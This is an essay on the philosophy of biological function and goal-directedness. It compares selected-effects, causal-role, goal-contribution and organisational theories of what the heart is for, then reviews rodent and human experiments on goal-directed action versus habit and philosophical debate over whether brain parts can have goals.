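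### What hearts contribute to an explanation

In 1975 Robert Cummins argued that Wright had looked in the wrong place. When physiologists say what the heart is for, they are usually explaining how the body works, not why it contains a heart. His definition is roughly this. In a system *S*, the function of *x* is to do *F*, relative to an explanation *E* of *S*'s capacity to do *C*, if and only if:

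1. *x* can do *F* in *S*; and
2. *E* correctly explains *S*'s capacity to do *C* partly by *x*'s capacity to do *F*.

The heart's capacity to pump helps explain how the circulatory system can carry oxygen and food to the tissues. Relative to that explanation, the heart's function is to pump, both in Davidson and in his copy.

The heart's thumping poses a difficulty for Cummins's account. Cummins himself noted that the heart's activity keeps the circulatory system from being entirely quiet. If a doctor wants to explain the sounds she hears through a stethoscope, her explanation will mention the heart's capacity to thump, and thumping is then the heart's function relative to that explanation. Similarly, a gene that causes cancer has a function relative to an explanation of how a tumour grows.

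We might try to exclude such cases by counting only contributions to some function of the larger system. Pumping would then count because circulation has a function, but circulation would have its function only through a still larger system, and so on. Cummins stopped this regress by saying that the relevant capacity is whichever one we are trying to explain. Once we have chosen a capacity, whether the heart contributes to it is a matter of fact. But on this theory, nothing about the body makes circulation a better choice than noise. John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter objected in 1987 that organs would have had their functions even if nobody had existed to take an interest in them.

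Disease is a further problem for Cummins. A heart too badly damaged to pump lacks the capacity to pump, so by his definition it lacks the function too. Its failure to pump would then not count as a defect.

### What hearts do for the organism's goals

Boorse's own theory, like Nagel's, explains functions by the goals of a whole system. On his definition, *X* is performing the function *Z* at time *t* if and only if:

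1. *X* is doing *Z* at *t*; and
2. its doing *Z* is making a causal contribution to a goal *G* of a goal-directed system *S*.

The heart's pumping supplies the tissues with oxygen, which keeps the animal alive. Staying alive is a goal of the animal, so it does not also have to be the function of something in a larger system, and this ends the regress that troubled Cummins. Cancer genes have no function in the body because they work against staying alive. The moon does not have the function of raising the tides, because the earth and its tides do not appear to have a goal that the moon serves.

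Boorse distinguishes performing a function from having one. A book in a soldier's pocket may happen to stop a bullet, and so perform that function once, but stopping bullets is not what the book is for. On his view, an organ's normal function is its statistically typical contribution to survival or reproduction in animals of the same species, sex and age group. A diseased heart that pumps poorly is therefore defective, while a wooden spoon that can't pump is not, because pumping is typical of hearts and not of spoons.

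The thump is a difficulty for this theory as well. The sound of the heart has helped some people survive, because a doctor heard something wrong with it. If medicine changed so that this became typical, Boorse's definition would imply that the heart was now for making a sound. He accepts this kind of result. He would say that holding up glasses had become a function of the nose if enough people came to wear them. A defender of Boorse could reply that pumping helps everyone at every moment, while the sound helps few people and only occasionally. But then pumping and thumping differ only in degree, when they seemed to differ in kind.

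Typical behaviour can also change for the worse. Suppose an epidemic left most human hearts unable to pump. Pumping would no longer be typical, but those hearts would surely still be malfunctioning. Boorse responds by averaging over a longer period, which one reader of his work puts at anything from two lifetimes to a thousand years. That seems sensible, but it makes the function of a living person's heart depend partly on the hearts of the dead, as the selected-effects theory does.

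Of these theories, only Boorse's and Nagel's make the heart's purpose depend on a goal of the organism. Neander says it depends on what happened to the animal's ancestors, which would be the same even if the animal had no goals. Cummins says it depends on what we want to explain. Even on Boorse's theory, the goal may belong to something other than the organism. A bird that eats insects keeps itself alive, but it also helps its genes to spread and keeps down the number of insects. Eating them might therefore have several functions, one for each system that has a goal.

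### Do functions need goals?

Tugby argues that functions depend on goals in general. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some functions have no history of selection behind them, so the selected-effects theory is too narrow.
2. Many causal contributions are not functions, so Cummins's theory is too broad.
3. Requiring a contribution to a goal lets in the turtle's flippers and keeps out the cancer gene.
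4. It also covers the functions that do come from selection. Past hearts contributed to their owners' goals of surviving and reproducing, which explains why there are hearts today.

Supporters of the selected-effects theory can resist the first step with Godfrey-Smith's appeal to recent selection. They can also deny that one theory must cover all functions. Justin Garson distinguishes asking why a trait is there from asking what it does, and a biologist may want a different notion of function for each question. Tugby grants that selection accounts for a large and important class of functions. His argument is compelling mainly if one wants a single account of all of them.

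There is a more serious reply to the fourth step. To explain why hearts are common, an evolutionary biologist needs to say that animals with better hearts left more offspring. She doesn't need to add that the animals had the goal of leaving offspring, and it is not clear what adding this would explain. This reply seems right about evolutionary explanations. It shows that one important kind of function does not depend on goals, so we cannot claim that all functions do.

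The selected-effects theory of function does not remove goals from physiology. William Harvey explained in 1628 that the heart pumps blood round the body, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory of natural selection. A supporter of selected effects can say that Harvey found a function without knowing what functions are, much as people knew water before chemists discovered its composition. But Harvey had found how the heart serves a living body, and a theory based on goals describes this more directly. Such a theory still has to explain why staying alive is a goal of the body when death, which every animal also reaches, is not considered one.

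### Kant's tree and the watch

In 1790, Immanuel Kant asked how something could be both a purpose and a product of nature. He took the clearest case of a purpose to be something a person makes according to an idea of it, such as a house. An organism looks like such a thing because its parts fit together so well, but it grows without a builder.

He answered that a natural purpose must be both cause and effect of itself, and he illustrated this with a tree. A tree produces other trees, which keeps the species going. It also produces itself, by taking in foreign matter and turning it into wood and leaves. Finally, its parts keep each other alive. The tree grows the leaves, but it will die if it loses them repeatedly.

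This gives two conditions on the parts. First, they must be there for the sake of the whole, meaning that their form and arrangement depend on their place in it. A watch meets this condition, since each wheel has its shape because of what the watch needs. Second, the parts must produce one another. A watch fails this condition, because one wheel may move another but never makes one, and a watch cannot replace a lost wheel. A heart meets both conditions. It pumps blood to the lungs, gut and liver, which in turn supply what it needs to maintain its own muscle.

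In the *Critique of Judgment*, Kant argues that human minds can only understand how some things in nature, such as organisms, are possible by thinking of a cause that acts on intentions. He did not go on to claim that these things could come only from such a cause, or conclude that organisms really have purposes. That would be a claim about the things themselves, and anyone who made it would have to prove it. He thought it absurd to hope for another Newton who could explain even a blade of grass by laws of nature that no intention had arranged.

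On this view, an anatomist who finds a valve in a vein is right to ask what it is for, and would make little progress without asking. She should also look for mechanical explanations as far as she can. Both are rules for investigating nature, so they do not contradict each other as two descriptions of nature might. But asking what the valve is for does not entitle her to infer that anything put it there for a purpose.

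Part of Kant's reason no longer holds. Natural selection can explain how well-fitted parts became common without any intention, so we no longer have to think of a designer. But his description of the organism does not depend on that reason. It is a claim about how the parts are connected, which biologists can investigate.

### Closure of constraints

The organisational account turns Kant's description into a theory of what organisms are really like. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* notes that its supporters often cite his phrase "organised and self-organising being" as a forerunner. These supporters include Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido, Alvaro Moreno and Leonardo Bich. On their account, an organism's own activity maintains the conditions the organism needs to exist, and this gives it a goal that no maker had to supply.

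The account relies on the idea of a constraint, which *What's at Stake in the Debate over Naturalizing Teleology?* (Nahas and Sachs, 2023) explains with a cannon. Exploding gunpowder releases energy in all directions, but the barrel channels it to drive the ball forward. The barrel is a constraint because it shapes the explosion while staying much the same itself, at least for the length of one shot. Constraints take work to make, and to repair when they wear out. People do that work for a cannon, whereas an organism channels some of its energy into rebuilding its own constraints.

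Maël Montévil and Mossio gave this idea a more exact form in 2015. A set of constraints is closed if each one depends on at least one other in the set for its production or upkeep, and at least one other depends on it. The heart belongs to such a set:

1. The heart's walls and valves make the blood flow one way. They hardly change during a single beat, so they are constraints on the flow.
2. Over days and weeks, the proteins in the heart's muscle break down, and the muscle has to make new ones. It also needs a constant supply of oxygen.
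3. The thin walls of the lungs let oxygen into the blood, and the lining of the gut lets in food. These are constraints as well.
4. The lungs and the gut would soon die without the blood that the heart sends them.

The body's constraints depend on one another in a closed pattern, although the body itself must take in food and air from its surroundings. This explains why the heart is not for thumping, since no other part of the body needs the sound to keep going. Doctors use the sound in diagnosis, but a patient whose heart beat silently would otherwise be no worse off.

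In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) define a function by this kind of closure. A trait has a function in a system if it helps to maintain the system's organisation, that organisation produces and maintains the trait, and the system contains distinct structures that contribute in different ways. They argue that this explains both why the trait exists and what it ought to do. A man's heart is there today partly because it pumped yesterday, so Wright's first condition holds within a single life. The heart of Davidson's copy would so have a function almost at once, even though the copy has no ancestors.

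The account does less well with a heart that has stopped. Such a heart contributes nothing to the organisation, which suggests that it has lost its function, when we want to say that it is failing to perform it. Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, address this by saying that pumping is the heart's function because the other organs presuppose it, meaning that they can keep going only if the heart pumps. These organs also presuppose a certain rate, so a heart can fail by beating too slowly for what the rest of the body is doing. A stopped heart still has its function during the few minutes in which a doctor might restart it, because the liver and the lungs still need it to pump.

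### A flame and a mother spider

A candle flame also seems to maintain itself. Its heat melts the wax, the liquid wax climbs the wick and turns to vapour, and the burning vapour gives off more heat. If this were enough for having a goal, the flame would have the goal of burning. Supporters of the organisational account exclude it because it has no distinct structures that help maintain it in different ways. Terrence Deacon, who has a similar theory, says that a flame or a whirlpool is simply the product of the conditions around it, and that nothing in it does work to keep it going.

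Critics reply that a candle has more structure than it first appears to have. Michael Faraday pointed out in his lectures on the candle that the flame draws air up the candle's sides. The air cools the outer edge of the wax, so a rim stays solid and holds the melted wax in a small cup. The rim helps feed the flame and the flame helps preserve the rim, which looks like two constraints that depend on each other. One could object that a manufacturer supplied the wick and the wax, but organisms do not make everything they depend on either. It is probably better to accept that closure comes in degrees and that a candle has very little. There would then be no sharp line between things with goals of their own and things without them.

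Some organisms destroy themselves rather than maintain themselves. A mother *Stegodyphus lineatus* spider feeds her young a liquid she regurgitates. Her tissues gradually break down to make it, and eventually the young eat her. This feeding must have a function, but it destroys the organisation that made it possible.

*Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011) argues that a parent and its offspring can count as parts of one organisation that lasts longer than either of them. The mother's feeding helps to maintain that organisation, which in turn produces mothers that feed their young. This saves the definition of a function, but the goal now belongs to a line of spiders, and a line of spiders does not catch prey or regurgitate food. If we say instead that feeding her young is the mother's own goal, then an organism can have goals that are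 contrary to its survival, so self-maintenance cannot be what makes them goals. The selected-effects theory avoids this problem, since mothers that fed their young this way left more descendants.

### Transplanted and artificial hearts

The theories also differ about hearts that did not grow in the bodies they serve.

| Theory | Transplanted heart | Artificial heart |
|---|---|---|
| Selected effects | Is for pumping because of what hearts did in the donor's ancestors | Is for pumping only because its designers chose it for that |
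| Causal role | Is for pumping, relative to an explanation of circulation | The same |
| Contribution to a goal | Is for pumping, because it helps to keep the patient alive | The same |
| Organisational | Is for pumping once the patient's body maintains it | Has at most a derived purpose, unless the patient's care of it counts |

A transplanted heart is a mild problem for the organisational definition, because the patient's organisation did not produce it. But the patient's blood soon supplies the materials from which the heart renews its proteins, and the patient's body depends on the heart. The surgeon cuts the heart's nerves, but the body still regulates its response to exercise, at first mainly through hormones in the blood. It seems right to say that the heart has become part of a different organism and now serves that organism's goals.

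An artificial heart helps to maintain the patient, but the patient's body does not rebuild its valves or power its motor. Supporters of the organisational account could accept that its purpose is derived, like the snare's, although it does for the patient exactly what the old heart did. Alternatively, they could point out that the patient keeps the pump running by charging its batteries, so that each maintains the other, which begins to look like closure. But people also maintain their fridges, which help to keep them fed. If this sort of upkeep is enough, fridges and many other kitchen appliances have functions in the same sense as livers.

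### Goals that are not a matter of life and death

Fulda (2025), in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, sets two requirements for any account on which organisms have goals of their own. The first, causal location, is to identify what in the physical world makes something an agent, without using words like "goal". The second, explanatory indispensability, is to show that we would lose an explanation if we described only the causes and left out the goals.

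Fulda thinks the organisational account meets the first demand but not the second. It locates agency in closed constraints and the energy that flows through them. But it treats goals as another kind of cause, and an explanation by goals has a different form. If a gazelle swerves left, the cheetah behind it turns left, and if the gazelle had swerved right, the cheetah would have turned right. The goal explains why the cheetah does whatever the chase requires. The fact that the cheetah must eat to survive does not explain why it would turn whichever way the gazelle did.

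An organ on its own rarely shows this pattern. If the heart stops, no other organ takes over the pumping. But if a person loses a lot of blood, the heart beats faster, many blood vessels narrow and the kidneys hold back water, all of which help keep up blood pressure. The body has several ways to reach the same result and uses more of them as the danger grows. So by Fulda's standard, the goal belongs to the organism, and the heart's faster beating is one means of reaching it.

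Fulda also objects that animals have many goals that their lives do not depend on. A lizard that misses an insect has failed, but it does not die. If a goal is whatever keeps the organisation in existence, it is hard to see how an organism could fail and survive.

Barandiaran and Rama's extension of the account to behaviour offers a partial answer. They start from habits, which maintain themselves much as a river deepens the bed that guides it. A single habit is more like a parasite than a creature with aims. But many habits that support one another form a network, and on their view this network has its own conditions for persisting. Goals guide behaviour within it. They compare a goal to a dip in a surface over which a ball is rolling, but add that this comparison is incomplete. If a goal were only the state in which a system tends to end up, no system could ever fail, and the main goal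 of every living thing would be to die.

They therefore require a behaviour to be sensitive to its goal from start to finish. The goal must shape how the behaviour begins, and the animal must be capable of persistence and plasticity while carrying it out. When the behaviour ends, success must lead on to something else, and failure must lead to another attempt or a switch to a different goal. Their example is a party guest who wants ginger ale. She looks in the fridge and the pantry, then goes to a shop, and finally finds some in a café. Each failure rules out one means but leaves the larger goal in place, so she can fail repeatedly with little at stake.

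Barandiaran and Rama apply this to a mistake that babies make at about eight to twelve months. An adult hides a toy several times in place A, where the baby finds it, and then hides it in place B while the baby watches. After a few seconds' delay, the baby reaches for A again. They say that the baby is after the toy throughout, but that practice has strengthened a way of reaching that no longer fits this goal. This explains the error without appealing to any threat to the baby's life.

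Their claim that blind repetition rules out a goal is the weak point. One of their examples is a person who compulsively checks a locked door. But as with Fabre's wasp, repeating one useless step does not show that the whole activity has no goal.

Fulda's own solution is to first identify agents by how they behave, as physicists identify viscosity by how liquids flow. Honey and water are both viscous to some degree, though they consist of different molecules. Similarly, an amoeba can chase its prey as a cheetah does, though it has no legs or brain. The next step is to find out what makes such behaviour possible in a given organism, and closure of constraints is a good candidate. It would explain how organisms come to be agents, but it wouldn't be the definition of an agent.

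Torpedoes are a problem for this otherwise attractive division of labour. A torpedo turns whichever way the ship turns, so judged by its behaviour, it is pursuing a goal too. Fulda says that its goal is derivative because its designers set it, whereas an organism determines its own. That difference lies in how the pursuer is made and what keeps it going, not in how it behaves, so the definition of an agent may have to include closure of constraints after all.

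## The rat at the lever: goal-directed action, habit and the brain regions behind them

A rat in a laboratory chamber presses a lever, and a food pellet drops into a tray. The rat may press because it wants the pellet, or only because it has pressed so often that the sight of the lever is enough to trigger the action. Both kinds of press look the same and usually produce food, so we can't distinguish them just by watching the rat. Psychologists have a test that distinguishes them, and neuroscientists have used it to find out which brain regions are involved.

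These researchers use "goal-directed" in the narrow sense, for behaviour caused partly by an inner state that represents the goal. They call lever presses that aren't goal-directed in this sense habits.

### Two conditions for a goal-directed action

According to Okasha, the psychologist Anthony Dickinson set two conditions for goal-directed action. The action must depend on whether the animal currently wants the outcome and on whether the action causes that outcome. A rat that meets both conditions will press the lever less if it stops wanting pellets or if pressing stops producing them.

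Christopher Adams and Dickinson devised an experiment for the first condition, now called outcome devaluation. The usual steps, as de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe them, are these:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for pellets.
2. Back in its home cage, the rat eats the same pellets and then feels sick, because the experimenter injects it with lithium chloride. Alternatively, the experimenter lets the rat eat pellets until it is full.
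3. The rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, and the experimenter counts its presses.

If pellets arrived during the test, the rat could learn that pressing now led to something nasty and would then stop, whatever had made it press before. Without pellets, it can respond to their loss of value only by combining two things it learned in different places: that the lever gives pellets and that pellets are now bad. All rats press less as the test goes on without food, so the experimenter compares rats that have learned to dislike the pellets with rats that still like them.

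In an experiment that Adams published in 1982, rats earned either 100 or 500 rewards by pressing a lever. Among the rats that had earned 100, those that no longer liked the food pressed less than those that still did, but among the rats that had earned 500, the two groups pressed equally.

Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, also tested the second condition. Mice that had learned to press a lever for a flavoured drink then got the drink every 20 seconds without pressing, but each press restarted the 20 seconds. A mouse that pressed every 15 seconds would never get a drink, so the best strategy was not to press.

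Okasha thinks the second condition is too strict. He argues that an animal can act on a desire without being able to learn what would follow if it acted differently. He prefers to call behaviour goal-directed when it is so flexible and complex that it cannot feasibly be explained without beliefs and desires. One candidate is the piping plover's display when a predator approaches its young, in which the bird pretends to have a broken wing. Carolyn Ristau found that the plover adjusts this display closely to where the predator is and how it moves, and argued that the bird wants to lead the predator away.

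Okasha's standard has the drawback of depending on how good researchers are at thinking of simpler explanations. An experimenter using Dickinson's conditions at least knows what to change and what to count.

### How practice makes a habit

Manusky and colleagues gave some mice two days of practice on the final stage of training and others seven. Before each test, a mouse could drink as much as it liked of one flavour, chocolate or vanilla, for 45 minutes. The mice with two days of practice pressed less if they had just drunk the flavour that their lever had delivered. The mice with seven days pressed about as much after either flavour. They also pressed more when pressing delayed the drink, and so got fewer drinks.

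Dickinson thought that practice turns an action into a habit because it makes the animal's rate of pressing steady, not simply because the action is repeated. On his account, a well-trained animal's rate varies so little that it no longer experiences a connection between how much it presses and how much food it gets, so it stops registering that its pressing produces the food.

The reward schedule can also hide this connection. Manusky's mice were on an interval schedule, in which a drink became available after 30 seconds on average and the next press collected it. If we ignore the time spent drinking, a mouse that pressed every two seconds would collect about 116 drinks an hour, and one that pressed every second would collect about 118. If one press in three had produced a drink instead, pressing twice as fast would have raised the total from 600 drinks an hour to 1,200.

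Results from rats that pressed a lever for alcohol fit Dickinson's account. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), about one press in three delivered alcohol. After at least 100 sessions, far more practice than the mice had, the rats still pressed less on average if they had just drunk alcohol.

Rats may also ignore devaluation for reasons other than habit. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017), rats ignored devaluation after two or eight sessions, responded to it after 16, and ignored it again after 31. The rats with 31 sessions clearly preferred the lever they knew to an unfamiliar one, but the rats with the least practice did not. Perhaps the least practiced rats ignored devaluation because they had not yet learned what their lever did.

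Even a genuine habit may have a goal in the wider sense. Suppose a woman's firm has moved, but one morning she absent-mindedly drives to the old office, finding a way round a closed road. Her driving is persistent and plastic, although it does not depend on where she now wants to be. Its goal may be the old office, much as the digger wasp's goal may have been only a closed burrow. Similarly, a rat that keeps pressing when it no longer wants pellets may still be aiming at something more immediate, such as getting the lever down.

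### Damaging one region at a time

In 1998 Bernard Balleine and Dickinson linked the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain near the midline, to learning which action leads to which outcome. Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau then compared two neighbouring parts of this cortex, the prelimbic and infralimbic regions, in an experiment published in 2003.

Killcross and Coutureau trained each rat to press one lever in one chamber and a different lever in another. One lever delivered pellets and the other sugar water. Each rat earned about 500 rewards from one lever and no more than 50 from the other. The researchers then let the rat fill up on one of the rewards for an hour and tested it in both chambers, where the levers now delivered nothing. On another day, they repeated the test after letting the rat fill up on the other reward.

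Before training, they had injected a toxin to kill cells in the prelimbic region of some rats and the infralimbic region of others. A third group had the surgery without the toxin. The results below come from ten rats with prelimbic damage, seven with infralimbic damage and ten with none.

| Damage | Lever with up to 50 rewards | Lever with about 500 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pressed less when full of its reward | No clear difference |
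| Prelimbic | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Infralimbic | Pressed less when full of its reward | Pressed less when full of its reward |

Prelimbic damage made rats perform even a new action as if it were a habit, while infralimbic damage kept a well-practised action goal-directed. We would not expect the results to differ this much by location if the damage had simply made the rats slow or forgetful. All three groups had pressed at similar rates by the end of training, about 15 times a minute on the well-practised lever and 8 on the other.

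The experiment is less decisive about the effect of practice. The rats earned most of the 500 rewards on an interval schedule, but all of the 50 on schedules that gave a reward after a number of presses. On Dickinson's account, the interval schedule itself could have helped make the practised press a habit. The statistical evidence that the effect of the damage depended on the amount of training also only just passed the usual threshold.

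Other researchers found a comparable division in the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain. Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004), in *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, trained rats on interval schedules to press for sugar, then made the sugar sickening. Undamaged rats kept pressing, but rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, the upper outer part, pressed less. In later experiments by Yin and others, by contrast, rats with damage to the rear of the dorsomedial striatum, nearer the midline, no longer adjusted to changes in the outcome's value or in whether their action caused it.

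Manusky and colleagues confirmed the role of the dorsolateral striatum without destroying tissue. They used a virus to make cells there respond to a drug that quiets them. Under the drug, mice with seven days of practice again pressed less for a flavour they had just had and when pressing delayed the drink.

The results so far suggest two circuits, each with one region of the cortex and one of the striatum, but other results complicate this account. In *Dorsomedial striatal neuroinflammation causes excessive goal-directed action control by disrupting astrocyte function* (2025), researchers inflamed the rear of the dorsomedial striatum instead of damaging or silencing it. The rats stayed goal-directed after training that made other rats form a habit. Interfering with this region can therefore make behaviour more habitual or more goal-directed, depending on how it affects the cells there.

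The timing of a region's activity also matters. Tran-Tu-Yen, Marchand and colleagues (2009), in *Transient role of the rat prelimbic cortex in goal-directed behaviour*, concluded that the prelimbic region is needed for goal-directed behaviour only temporarily. The infralimbic region's activity seems to be important during the press itself. Barker, Glen and colleagues (2018), in *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding*, used light to quiet this region only while mice were pressing, and the mice became sensitive again to whether pressing brought the reward.

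Dickinson's two conditions may also depend on different parts of the brain. Coutureau, Esclassan and colleagues (2012) found in *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes* that rats with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex could still adjust when the link between action and reward changed. A rat might therefore meet one condition and fail the other, in which case "goal-directed" would refer to more than one capacity.

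Recordings from intact brains are harder to interpret than the effects of damage. In *Distinct recruitment of dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum erodes with extended training* (2019), differences in how strongly rats responded to devaluation had little connection with how active either part of the striatum was. The review *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013) suggests that in an undamaged animal the two systems depend on each other and probably control behaviour together. Removing one system shows what the other can do alone, which may differ from what it normally does.

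### Why people are harder to turn into creatures of habit

In a 2009 study of only 31 people, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that practice had the same effect on humans in a laboratory. The volunteers pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack, then ate one kind until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, those with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing as before.

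De Wit and colleagues then tried five times to produce habits through extra training, twice using Tricomi's task, and failed each time. In another of the five experiments, students pressed a left or right foot pedal to avoid an electric shock to the wrist on that side. Some practised each response twice and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that it was safe. The students who had practised more were no more likely than the others to press the pedal for that wrist.

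Other researchers who repeated Tricomi's experiment also found no effect of extra training, but they found that many people ignored devaluation even after one day. They suggested that the task creates habits so fast that further practice adds nothing. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, proposed that these people still wanted the snack, since someone who is full can earn crisps to take home.

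They tested this with 107 volunteers, who pressed keys for pictures of diamonds and gold bars. Both pictures added to their pay at first, but the volunteers then learned that one would now reduce it. After one day of training, 31 of 55 people clearly pressed less for that picture, as did 40 of 52 after three days, so if anything, extra practice made people more goal-directed. The people who adjusted least also tended to show a smaller difference in how much they liked the two pictures, which suggests that some had misunderstood the change.

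Johri, Kluen and colleagues (2026) report contrary evidence in *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*. They scanned the brains of 199 people who swiped left or right for silver and gold coins. Of the 108 people in the main group, 53 seemed to respond out of habit after brief training. Activity during training in the posterior putamen, the human counterpart of the rat's dorsolateral striatum, predicted who would do so with about 63 per cent accuracy, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. The prediction was also better than chance for people they had kept out of the original analysis.

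To guard against misunderstanding, Johri and colleagues offered people the two coins directly and excluded the few who did not prefer the one that still had value. But people who remembered which swipe earned which coin were more likely to be goal-directed. Some of the supposedly habitual people may therefore have wanted the right coin but forgotten how to get it, rather like the rats after two sessions.

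Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think that people do form habits, but can usually override them when they have time to think. They cite experiments in which people fell back on a practised response when they had to answer very quickly, and corrected it when they had longer. If they are right, the devaluation test shows what is controlling an action at that moment, and a person who passes may still have the habit.

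### Can a part of the brain want a pellet?

The experiments with damaged brains show what a rat needs to act for a goal, just as covering a thermostat's sensor shows what the thermostat needs to control the temperature. They help to locate the control, but whether a region such as the prelimbic cortex or the dorsomedial striatum has the goal is a separate question.

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argued that it is a mistake about language to credit a part of an animal with something that only the whole animal can do. They called this the mereological fallacy, from the Greek *meros*, a part. They found it throughout neuroscience, in claims that the brain or one of its regions believes, decides or interprets things.

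Their argument develops a remark of Ludwig Wittgenstein's, that we can say only of a human being, or of something that behaves like one, that it sees or is blind. Applied to the rat, it would run like this:

1. What entitles us to say that a rat wants food is the way it behaves. It searches, runs to the tray, eats, and loses interest when it is full.
2. A region of the brain does none of these things, so nothing it does could count as wanting food.
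3. Nothing it does could count as not wanting food either. The claim that it wants food is therefore not false but senseless.

Bennett and Hacker accepted that scientists can give an old word a new meaning or use a figure of speech. They objected that scientists then draw conclusions that follow only from the ordinary meaning. For example, someone who says that the prelimbic region "wants the pellet" and the infralimbic region "wants to press" may start to wonder how one region persuades the other.

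Dennett, who had used the story of the digger wasp in his own work, was one of their targets. He replied that he had himself distinguished, in a 1969 book, between what a person does and what the person's parts do. He agreed that nobody should credit part of a brain with a full-blown belief or desire, but said that scientists attribute a weaker version to it, without the usual understanding or responsibility. Similarly, a small child can sort of believe that her father is a doctor when she has only a vague idea of what doctors are. He thought that whether it makes sense to talk about brains in this way depends on whether it helps to explain how they work, not on ordinary usage.

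The example of the child is not very convincing because, unlike a piece of cortex, she meets some of the ordinary conditions for having the belief. She can point to her father and say that he makes people better. Dennett is more convincing when he says that a new use of a word can be worthwhile if it leads to good explanations, but Bennett and Hacker need not deny this.

Their argument is also weaker against goals in the wider sense. The kidneys and muscles that keep the blood's water content steady are only part of an animal, and we can say that this system has a goal without implying that it wants anything. So attributing a goal to a part is not always a fallacy, and whether a particular part has one depends on what it does.

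### Simpler and simpler parts

An old objection to explaining a mind by its parts is that it leads to an endless regress. If a rat finds food because something inside it knows where the food is and wants it, we still have to explain how that smaller creature, or *homunculus*, knows and wants things. It would need another homunculus inside it, and so on for ever.

Dennett answered in the 1970s that the series can end if each set of parts is less clever than the one before. We explain an intelligent system by a team of simpler subsystems, and each of those by a team of even simpler ones. At the bottom are parts that only have to be on or off, and we can replace those with a machine.

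William Lycan, another philosopher, developed the idea with the example of recognising a face. One subsystem might turn the image into a code and another compare the code with stored ones. The first could lay a grid over the image and go through it square by square. It would need only something like a light meter, which registers whether each square is dark but does not recognise anyone.

Lycan thought that a brain can be described at more than two levels, and that the descriptions become less purposeful by degrees as we go down from the mind to the matter that makes it up. Similarly, the same small object can be described as a collection of molecules, a strip of metal, a thing that moves the tumblers of a lock, a key, and a means of getting into a hotel room. Each description has more to do with purposes than the one before it, and he saw no point in the series at which purpose suddenly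 begins.

This is plausible for functions. The key is for opening a door, and its notches are for moving the tumblers. In the rat, the dorsomedial striatum presumably has a function in choosing actions, and its cells have functions in carrying signals. An ion channel, a tiny pore in the cell membrane that opens and closes, has the function of letting charged particles through. We have to go further down, perhaps to the channel's atoms, to find something without a function.

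Goals do not seem to weaken in the same way as we move from an animal to its parts. A rat with little practice at the lever will press less if pellets make it sick, and a hungry one will look for food elsewhere if the lever stops working. The rat's dorsomedial striatum contributes to this pursuit of food but does not have a weaker version of the goal itself. If we cut the connections between this region and the muscles, there is no sign that the region would try to get pellets another way.

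At the level of cells, though, there may be a different goal. In experiments reported in 1998, Gina Turrigiano and colleagues blocked the signals that normally inhibit rat brain cells growing in a dish. The cells fired much more often at first, but over two days they weakened the connections through which other cells excited them, and their firing rates fell back close to normal. This is negative feedback around something like a set point, and by the standard of persistence it is evidence of a goal.

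The goal of such a cell would be a certain rate of firing, not food or a faint desire for it. An ion channel, one level further down, doesn't correct anything. It opens when the voltage across the cell membrane changes, as a marble rolls when someone tilts the bowl. Goals therefore seem to be present at some levels and absent at others, and to differ between levels, rather than fading steadily from the rat to the molecule. Lycan and Dennett show how a creature with goals can consist of parts that do not share them, even to a small degree.

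### An inner state that stands for the goal

Even if no part of the brain wants the pellet, the rat may want it because something in its brain represents the pellet. Okasha proposes that such inner representations are the best candidate for what all goal-directed processes have in common. A representation of a goal is an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that stands for the end state and helps to cause the behaviour.

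Okasha makes this proposal because he thinks accounts based on behaviour have failed. They have trouble with marbles in bowls and with goals that don't exist, and they also fit people badly. Some people take up a goal, drop it at the first setback and do something else. They had the goal even though they showed little persistence. Okasha thinks we count their behaviour as goal-directed because of the representation that caused it, not because it resembles the control of body temperature.

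He also prefers representations to Mayr's inherited programs. Biologists now know that genes respond constantly to conditions inside and outside the cell, which makes it doubtful that they work as a program that starts and controls the process. Cognitive scientists already use the idea of representation widely, and it can explain how some animals reach their goals. An animal might have an internal state that represents its goal, compare that state with its current situation, and act to reduce the difference.

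The devaluation test gives this proposal some of its best support. A rat that has been sick after eating pellets presses the lever less in a test where no pellets appear, so something inside it must connect the lever with pellets. But the test also shows that representing an outcome is not enough to make it a goal. The rat presses less because it still expects pellets from the lever but now values them less, so they are no longer its goal. Okasha's account must therefore include a state that both represents the outcome and moves the animal towards it.

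Simple organisms are harder to fit into an account that requires a represented goal. The memory of *E. coli* is a trace of the concentration it has just left, and nothing in the cell obviously represents where the food is. Either the bacterium is not goal-directed, or "representation" has to include states that do much less than the rat's. Okasha himself says that comparing a represented goal with the actual state explains some, but not all, goal-directed animal behaviour.

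Okasha thinks development is the hardest case for his proposal. Mayr and Nagel both considered a tadpole's growth into a frog a clear case of a goal-directed process. For the proposal to cover it, some state in the tadpole would have to represent the frog, and Okasha thinks this would presumably be a state of its genes. Nagel had already rejected the idea that anything in a tadpole's genetic material resembles a desire or a belief. Okasha's proposal doesn't require this, because a representation can be much simpler than a belief.

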